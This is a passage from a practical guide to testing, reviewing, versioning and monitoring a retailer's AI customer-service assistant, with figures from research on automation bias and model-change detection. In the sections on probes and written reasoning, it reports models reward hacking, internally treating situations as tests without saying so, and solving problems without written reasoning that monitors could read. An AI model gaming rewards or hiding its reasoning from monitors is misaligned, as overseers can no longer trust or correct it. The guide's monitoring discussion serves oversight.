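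A deployer that controls these settings can calibrate each combination separately and use the most cautious threshold. This protects every listed combination, but it makes the sets larger and sends more cases to staff. A customer of a hosted model may not know the provider's numerical precision and usually can't choose it. The retailer could keep scoring a fixed set of labelled complaints and stop relying on the guarantee if the results shift.

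Free text is harder because a correct reply can take many forms. Some methods sample several replies and treat them as the list of options, but the correct reply may not be among them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that this limits the guarantees such methods can provide. For example, if ten samples include a correct reply for only 85% of past questions, no threshold can provide a valid 90% guarantee. The retailer will therefore find conformal methods more useful for sorting complaints than for checking explanations of the returns policy.

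### Probes on internal activity

While a model computes an answer, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build one, engineers collect examples in which the model did and did not show a given behavior, record the activations, and fit a weight to each number. A simple probe multiplies new activations by these weights, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. This takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

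Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and its probes can detect this signal in real time. The probes rely only on the signal appearing when the cheating does, whether or not the model "knows" it is cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

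A probe detects only what engineers trained it to detect, so a probe for cheating may miss an accidental misreading of the returns policy. Probes also have the same base-rate problem as filters. If a probe flags 2% of good answers, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms a month at the retailer.

### Translating activity into text

Researchers can also turn activations into readable descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model they wanted to study. One learned to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learned to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encouraged the first copy to put useful information into its description.

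Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although this didn't appear in its written output. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the training didn't directly reward accuracy or clarity. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, and a deployer should be just as cautious about a plausible description.

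In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. If Anthropic still has to improve and evaluate such monitors despite having full access to its own models, deployers have good reason to keep their spending limits and other external controls.

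### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a filter or a person can check it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as promising but imperfect, and warns that it might not last. A model can do part of its computation without writing it down, so the text may leave out whatever determined the answer.

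Recent models have made that concern more pressing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (December 2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

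Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting errors than for confirming that an answer is correct. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the customer has no receipt but then approves a refund that needs one, staff have a contradiction to investigate. If the reasoning looks sensible, the refund could still be wrong. The retailer should log the reasoning when its provider supplies it, but some providers return only a summary, which may leave out the important line.

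A customer of a hosted model can't probe or translate its activations, because they stay on the provider's machines. The retailer can ask whether the provider runs such monitors, what they look for and whether it tells customers about alarms. Monitors built to detect cheating or misuse may not flag a wrong return deadline.

The retailer could do this work itself if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained translators for popular open models. The retailer could also keep a hosted model to answer customers and have an open-weight model, with a probe attached, read each conversation. The probe would then work as another filter on the text, since it would have no access to the activity inside the hosted model that produced the reply.

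## Using human review

Most automatic checks end in an alarm, and a person then has to decide how to respond. People can also approve an action before it happens, read a random sample of finished conversations, or switch the assistant off. These tasks catch different errors, and the reviewer needs different information for each.

| Kind of review | What it can catch | What it misses | What the reviewer needs |
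|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A wrong refund, before the money moves | Wrong refusals and bad advice, which leave no action to approve | The customer's message, the order, the policy and the proposed amount, with time to read them while the customer waits |
| Review of flagged cases | Errors of the kind the filter looks for | Every error the filter lets through | The whole conversation and the reason for the alarm |
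| Random sampling afterwards | Kinds of error that nobody expected | Most individual errors | A written standard and the final outcome of each case |
| Power to stop the system | A failure that keeps repeating | Single errors | Hourly totals, a normal range to compare them with, and a switch that works |

Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. On the earlier assumptions, the retailer's filter misses 100 wrong answers among the 48,610 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 300 unflagged answers would include none of those errors in 54% of months. But if an outdated policy page made 3% of answers wrong, a sample of that size would include about nine wrong answers, and staff would probably notice.

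The person who can switch off the assistant should monitor totals, because a reviewer reading one conversation could not tell if the assistant had paid the same invalid claim 60 times since noon. Staff should practise switching it off at a quiet time, so that they know the switch works and where customers go when it is used.

### The load on reviewers

The filter sends staff 1,390 cases a month, of which 400 contain a real error. Two minutes may be enough to read a reply, but a reviewer who also opens the order and the policy page might need three, which makes about 70 hours a month. If the filter flags a share s of all errors and reviewers catch a share r of the flagged ones, then:

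errors that get through = all errors × (1 − s × r)

If the filter flags 80% of 500 monthly errors and reviewers catch 70% of those, 220 errors still get through. Reviewers miss 120 of these, and even perfect reviewers would not catch the other 100, because the filter never flagged them. Reviewers can also spoil good answers. If they wrongly changed 5% of the 990 correct answers that the filter flagged, about 50 customers would be worse off.

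The monthly total doesn't show when cases build up. The filter flags about 46 cases a day, so if nobody reviews at weekends, reviewers start Monday with a backlog of more than four and a half hours. If traffic doubles in December but staffing stays the same, either the queue grows or each case gets 90 seconds. The retailer should decide beforehand which cases to leave unreviewed, because reviewers under pressure will otherwise make that decision themselves by skimming.

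### How often people accept wrong advice

The 70% is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers caught 82% of the spelling errors the researchers had planted, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the planted figures taken from the wrong cell of a table. They caught 31% of the planted errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for which figures counted.

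A wrong order number resembles the first two kinds of error, and a misapplied returns rule resembles the third. If the retailer's reviewers caught only 31% of flagged errors, 376 of the 500 would get through. Staff who know the policy should do better than online workers who had read three screens of instructions. Paying staff more may not help. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the online workers made no consistent difference, though it was only 75p. Online workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it.

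The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

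Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

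That difference covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger. But the comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so even a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation could have scored lower. Over-reliance may therefore not explain all 14 points.

People may also accept some errors more readily than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, and were told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. When the work deserved 8, teachers who thought an AI had given the 5 chose marks further from 8 than those who thought a colleague had. The difference was 22% in a regression and about 14% in the plain averages. When the work deserved 2, the label made no significant difference.

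Teachers who thought a colleague had marked too harshly still missed the fair mark by about 1.4 points on average, although the exercise showed them which answers were right. So some apparent deference to AI is a general tendency to defer to an existing judgment. If the pattern carries over to shops, the retailer's staff might be more likely to let a wrong refusal stand than a wrong refund.

### Showing the evidence

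Giving reviewers a written explanation of the assistant's decision can make matters worse, even though it is an obvious remedy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time.

| What came with the AI's wrong answer | Share of people who agreed with it |
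|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| An explanation | 83% |
| Links to sources | 68% |
| Both | 77% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the levels are high and matter less than the differences. Links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful anyway.

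*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar difference among tutors and online workers who judged tutoring decisions. Written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. The effort of checking may explain much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

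The retailer's review screen should therefore show the policy sentence and the order line rather than link to them, since many reviewers won't click a link. It can keep the assistant's justification behind a button.

### Deciding first and second opinions

Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In principle this stops them from anchoring on its suggestion, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, but that three of them failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the most effective measures were often the ones users found most frustrating.

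*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. The trial provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians, so following it was usually right.

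The retailer can easily have reviewers decide on a refund before they see the assistant's proposal. The screen shows the claim, the order and the policy, and the proposal appears only after the reviewer picks "refund" or "refuse". The retailer could do this for large refunds and have a second person settle any disagreement.

Warning reviewers about a specific case may work better than giving them a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult six LLM recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three models of other families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half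 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The light may also be green when the other models make the same error as ChatGPT, and a reviewer who trusts the light would then look less carefully.

General warnings have had modest effects. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which warning students about ChatGPT's inaccurate summaries led them to check the summaries more often, but warning them about its mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said the time limit made them check less.

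### Planted errors

Reviewers also stop checking when nobody notices whether they do. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research that found the main reason service workers did not validate AI-generated content was that no one was paying attention to the errors. Lapses in checking are harder to prevent when the assistant is better, because most of the filter's alarms are then false and a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says that people "just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks".

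The retailer could mix 20 deliberately wrong replies into the review queue each month, which would add an hour of work. Staff should know about the planted replies, and software must stop them from reaching customers. After five months, the retailer would have 100 planted replies, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about nine percentage points if it is near 70%.

Errors planted to test human reviewers have to resemble the assistant's real ones, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may miss omissions too, but Litvak didn't test human reviewers. There appears to be no controlled study of whether planting errors makes human reviewers of AI output more careful,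 so the stronger reason to plant them is to measure how much reviewers miss.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Software companies have already had to review far more AI-assisted work without many more people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code.

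Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
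| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden increase in changes that engineers had to withdraw, but it doesn't show that the thinner review was just as good. Engineers often fix a fault with a new change instead of a revert, and they can't revert a fault they haven't noticed. He and colleagues add that counting reverts misses incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The number of reverts per developer also increased, though more slowly than the number of pull requests.

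The revert rate also cannot show why quality held up, if it did. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the code may have improved, or the earlier review comments may never have prevented many reverts. The retailer's nearest equivalent is the share of refunds that staff later reverse. That figure would leave out invalid refunds that nobody questioned and customers who accepted a wrong refusal and shopped elsewhere.

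### Lasting principle or formality

Some people regard human review as a permanent part of good design. Pan and colleagues found human review in most of the deployed agents for which they had answers, and European law will require human oversight of high-risk systems. A good argument for keeping human review is that a person can notice when a rule is wrong for the case at hand, which no check written in advance will do.

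VentureBeat's surveys offer weak evidence that companies are becoming keener to keep people involved. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they allowed certain changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, including 32% who already allowed it. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents, so sampling error alone is about nine points either way.

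The two samples were separate and self-selected, and the August one contained more people with the final say on AI purchases, though the figure fell among them too. The denominator also matters. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (July 2026) reported two thirds across 157 enterprises, and the August figure falls to 47% if it includes organisations without autonomous agents. The question was about releasing changes to live systems, so the figures don't directly measure who checks a refund or a reply.

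Opponents expect human review to continue but become a formality. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can "become ceremonial", and software shows signs of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. For changes without traceable AI use, the share that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 rate. For AI-assisted changes, they had fallen to 36%. The drop probably overstates the loss of attention, because even a careful reviewer may leave fewer comments per line on longer changes.

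Sceptics of reviewing everything have the better evidence. As their load grows, reviewers approve more and comment less, and a count of approvals doesn't reveal this change. But this is more an argument against unlimited queues than against reviewers. A person who sees twenty difficult cases a day, with the evidence on the screen and a known rate of catching errors, works under very different conditions from one who clears two hundred.

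The retailer can protect that job by limiting the assistant according to how many cases staff can review, in addition to the daily refund limit. At three minutes a case, one reviewer can handle 20 an hour. When the queue is longer than the staff on duty can clear that day, the software could stop the assistant from proposing large refunds and tell customers that a person will reply the next day. Sales managers will dislike this in December, so the owner should get their agreement in the summer.

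## Handling changes to models and prompts

The retailer's test results apply only to the version of the assistant it tested, and the assistant will change. The retailer can test its own changes before releasing them to customers. Changes that the provider doesn't announce are harder to handle, because the retailer first has to notice them.

### One version number for everything

The retailer should use a single version number to cover everything that shapes the assistant's answers: the system prompt, the model snapshot and its host, settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, the output schema, the filters, the policy pages and the software that searches them. Each conversation log should include that number. If a customer complains in March about a refusal in January, staff can then rebuild the version of the assistant that the customer used.

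A prompt is easy to edit casually because it is plain English. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls a prompt a behavioural specification and recommends putting every edit through the same checks as a code change. Even Anthropic released a faulty prompt change in April 2026.

The search software also needs a version. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword-search formula, with three newer search models and counted how often each found at least one relevant passage in its first ten results. On 648 financial questions, a model called BGE raised the number of successes from 306 to 462, but it failed on 28 questions that BM25 had handled, or 9% of the earlier successes. Small adjustments to BM25's settings lost only two to four earlier successes. Merging the old and new rankings reduced the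 losses but often made the overall gain smaller. If a new search stops finding the retailer's gift-card page, the assistant may give wrong answers about gift cards even though nobody has changed the prompt or the model.

Changing a model's settings can affect its behaviour as much as changing its prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open-weight model on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful content, then tested their behaviour on other subjects. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, even a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A team that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money is therefore releasing an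 untested configuration.

### The regression set

A regression set is a test set that a team keeps fixed and reruns after every change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes filling it with core tasks and past failures and running it whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the documents changes. Zhou illustrates the proposal with an assistant in clinical research software but does not measure how many faults the regression set prevents.

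The retailer's set might have 500 cases, made up of the 300 ordinary conversations and 100 rare cases it already has, plus 100 past failures. The combined pass rate is only for comparing versions. The same scorer has to mark both versions, because upgrading a judge model can change the score even if the system's answers stay the same.

The retailer should also look at each group of cases separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score stayed the same even though two of the behaviours had changed.

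### Comparing 500 cases one by one

Suppose the engineers try a newer model. The score rises from 92% to 94%, and somebody proposes releasing the new model that afternoon. The table shows the results for the 500 cases.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 435 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 5 |

The small rise in the average hides 60 changed results. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether such a split could easily be chance. It ignores the 440 unchanged cases, since they give no hint of which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other. About 30 of the 60 would newly fail, with a variance of 60 / 4 = 15. Call the number of newly failing cases b and the number of newly passing cases c. The squared distance of b from its expected value, divided by the variance,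 then simplifies to:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 35)² / 60 = 1.67

The statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four, so the retailer can't yet claim an improvement. If 12 cases had newly passed and 2 had newly failed, the average would have risen by the same two points, but the statistic would have been 7.14.

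*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to detect quality loss in models that engineers have made cheaper to run. With enough cases, the adapted test can detect a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points. The retailer's 500 cases are far too few for that. If the share of results that changed stayed at 12%, the retailer would need about 2,350 cases for an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of two percentage points.

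Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping cases whose results rarely change, since running them costs money and adds nothing to the comparison. On one large benchmark, this removed almost half the questions and kept most of the informative ones. The retailer could use a shortened set for quick checks, but its safety cases belong in every full run, even if the assistant has never failed them.

Somebody has to read the 25 new failures, regardless of the average. Fixing a needless question about an order number can wait, but a single reply that a cracked kettle is safe should stop the release.

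Some of the 25 may be noise, so Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two runs of the same version. Kaplan cites a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which two runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, which would mean 14 or 35 of the retailer's 500 cases. Only five of the 500 fail under both versions, so the two versions fail on almost entirely different cases. Either the new model is very different or many of the failures are random, and a second run of the old version would help the engineers tell which. They could also run each of the 25 cases ten times on both versions, which would cost about £10 at the earlier prices.

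*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests ways to predict which requests a new model version will get wrong, using old and new versions of small open-weight models. In one example, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but the newer one named the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, the difference between the two versions' token probabilities was more often helpful. No signal was best everywhere, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

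Sheng and Lu also tried sending risky requests back to the old model, as a proof of concept. Their signals for identifying risky requests require access to a model's internals or full token probabilities, which most customers of hosted models lack. Routing requests by topic is cruder but doesn't require this access. If most of the 25 failures concern gift cards, the retailer's software can keep sending gift-card questions to the old version until engineers have fixed the new one.

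### A small share of traffic and a way back

Before any customer sees the new version, the retailer can run it in shadow. The new version receives real messages and proposes refunds, but customers see only the old version's replies, and no code acts on the new version's proposals. Running both versions on all traffic would add about £1,000 a month under the earlier assumptions. The comparison is fairest for the first reply, because after that the customer is responding to what the old version wrote.

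The next step is a release to perhaps 5% of customers. The software should assign customers rather than messages, so that nobody deals with two versions in one dispute. On the earlier figures, the new version would handle about 2,500 conversations and 150 refund decisions a month. If a fault made one refund decision in 20 wrong, there would be an 83% chance of at least one wrong decision among the first week's 35. But if the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the retailer would expect less than one wrong decision in the whole month. A small release therefore limits the damage from gross faults and exposes the assistant to messages that nobody thought to test, but it is a poor way to measure small differences.

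Zhou recommends setting the stopping criteria before a limited release. The retailer might decide to stop after two confirmed wrong refunds or one piece of unsafe advice. A team that sets the limit afterwards, when the launch has already been announced, will be tempted to dismiss the second wrong refund as bad luck.

A rollback has to restore the whole previous version. If engineers rewrote the prompt for the new model and then restore only the old model, customers get an untested combination. Staff should practise the rollback before the launch and note the date on which the provider will retire the old snapshot, because they can't roll back after that. A rollback also doesn't recover refunds that the new version has already paid.

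### A release gate and a forced migration

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) combines several of these steps into a framework for deployers. A "production contract" sets measurable rules for the model's behaviour. Tests are grouped by kind of risk, and a "compatibility gate" blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. For a coding assistant, the suggested requirements are a pass rate above 95% for complex database code, perfect formatting of structured data, and no security violations.

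They tested much less than they proposed. They wrote 25 prompts in three areas and ran each by hand three to five times on seven Claude models through the public website. Database and login code stayed stable across models, while several models failed tasks that required structured data, which supports their advice to score each group separately. But they acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, and they did not run a gate on a live product. Checking a rule of no security violations also requires far more than 25 prompts, since even 125 independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of 2.4%.

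Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they take this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. Chance could explain the result equally well, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how their company, Tursio, had to replace the model behind its search tool twice because OpenAI withdrew the models it used. Tursio built the tool, which turns plain-language questions into database queries, on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting that model down. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI withdrew with three months' notice, and then to GPT-4.1.

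The old prompts passed all the regression tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so when a user asked for a trend "over time", it no longer put the results in date order. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't interpret. The engineers added explicit rules and examples to the prompts, which grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

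That 100% pass rate is limited evidence of reliability, because the engineers revise failing prompts until the tests pass. They report no score on questions held out from the revisions, so new questions might still fail. They did build a separate set of 110 questions from customers' workloads for future migrations. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues write that the new routine reduces this to a couple of weeks. They planned to have a language model rewrite the failing prompts but had not yet done so.

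Tursio's experience also complicates sensible advice from Badagi and colleagues, who recommend testing a new model with the existing prompts before changing any of them. This isolates the effect of changing the model, but it can make a better model look worse, since the engineers fitted those prompts to its predecessor. The retailer should use the first run to find out what broke, then adapt the prompt before deciding whether to release.

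### Detecting unannounced changes

Much of the early concern about changing models came from the 2023 study that Kaplan cites, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They reported that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Critics pointed out that the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, so correct code could fail the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the study compared openly different versions, so it did not show a silent update. Even so, a product that ran the code exactly as it arrived would have broken.

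Researchers have since developed better ways to detect a change from outside, the most direct of which is to compare many answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint, the address where a provider serves a model. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between the new answers and an earlier batch. It then pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the one measured. If this rarely happens, the answers have probably changed.

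In trials, the next hourly check detected a switch to a different model, a newer version, different serving software or lower numerical precision. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

Detecting changes is much cheaper when the provider returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests, again using random splits. It can detect a change as small as one additional training step.

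Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts after which two next tokens are almost tied. After an ordinary prompt at temperature zero, one token is clearly the most likely and remains so even if the model changes slightly. On a border input, tiny rounding differences determine which token is chosen, so both appear over repeated requests. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. To find border inputs, the method sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Later checks send five of these prompts, three times each.

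| | Comparing answers | Token probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 per check | 1 an hour, averaged over a day | 15 per check |
| Accuracy (AUC) | Not given | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Cost of hourly monitoring | Not given | $0.14 a year | $2.20 a year |
| Where it works | Any endpoint | 23% of endpoints on one large marketplace | 78% of 131 commercial endpoints |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Both AUC figures come from small open-weight models that the researchers altered on purpose, and performance on a large commercial model may differ. An older method of comparing answers reached an AUC of only 0.67 in the 2025 tests, at $146 a year.

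A high AUC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Suppose a border input has two equally likely tokens. Three requests will all return the same token one time in four, raising a false alarm even if nothing has changed. Eight requests would reduce the false alarm rate to less than 1%, but hourly checks would still raise about 68 false alarms a year. In their live monitoring, the researchers therefore averaged over several prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. That makes an alarm more credible, but the retailer's assistant would make about 400 refund decisions in that time.

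With this rule, the researchers flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one case, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

The token-probability study flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspicions, two did not answer and two declined to give details, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were false. If real changes are as rare as the flagged ones, at 0.86 per endpoint per year, a detector that wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of days will produce about four false alarms for each real change.

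### After an alarm

An alarm shows that outputs have shifted but not why. New parameters, lower precision, a hidden instruction and replacement hardware can each trigger an alarm. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. An alarm also can't show whether the retailer's refunds have become better or worse.

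The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A stricter filter on the word "knife", or a cheaper model for long conversations, might not affect the reply to the test prompt "x". Checks can also miss intermittent faults. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A check that sent three requests during that peak would have missed the affected servers 59% of the time.

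Providers' own labels can't establish whether a model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's older interface attaches a "fingerprint" to each response, meant to identify the server configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 fingerprints over two months, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Each dated snapshot returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. They analysed the fingerprints rather than the answers, and a changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean changed behaviour. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

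Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers could run models on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration. This would give far stronger evidence than any outside test, but it requires the provider's cooperation and equipment not yet deployed at commercial scale.

For a deployer with one assistant, rerunning its own cases is probably the better investment, because they test refunds directly. Besides the nightly run of 100 refund cases, the retailer could run all 500 cases weekly for about £10 a run, or £520 a year. A cheap detector would also be useful, because it can trigger an extra run between the weekly ones. If that run shows new failures, the retailer can lower the refund limit the same day, send the failing cases to the provider, and try the same snapshot on another host.

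### Pinning or upgrading

Pinning a model snapshot only postpones migration. Badagi and colleagues write that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A deployer that waits for the retirement notice may have to rewrite its prompts in a hurry. Tursio, for example, got three months' notice.

A retailer that upgrades early, while the old snapshot is still available, can go back to it if the new model performs badly, or keep it for the requests that the new model gets wrong. Neither option is open to a retailer that migrates on the last day. Upgrades also bring improvements. The 35 newly passing cases in the example represent customers who would otherwise get a wrong answer.

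On the other hand, every upgrade breaks something. If each upgrade takes two weeks, as at Tursio, four a year would take engineers eight weeks. They would also have to read through new failures each time, and might never have a stable version to improve.

The retailer would do best to pin its snapshot and run the regression set on each new model, without committing to adopt it. One planned migration a year should normally be enough. It should take place in spring, well away from the Christmas freeze, while the old snapshot has at least three months left. The retailer should migrate earlier if a new model fixes something serious, and should never use preview models for refunds. If the new model still fails its safety cases a month before the old snapshot is retired, the owner can switch to the retailer's reserve open-weight model, provided it passes those cases, or limit the assistant to questions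 about deliveries until the engineers fix the failures.

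## Monitoring in production and learning from incidents

A version that passes the regression set and a small release can still fail later, when the provider changes something or customers ask something new. The retailer then has to notice the failure, limit the damage and work out what happened from records it was already keeping.

### What to record for each request

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends saving inputs, outputs, version identifiers and settings, along with a time-stamped history of changes to safeguards and tool access. The retailer's log could contain the following.

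| What the software saves | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version number of the assistant, plus the model name and host that the provider reports | Which configuration answered the customer |
| The exact text sent to the model, including policy passages, and the text it returned | Whether the model had the right facts, and whether the failure happens again on a replay |
| Each tool call, its arguments and the tool's reply | Whether money moved |
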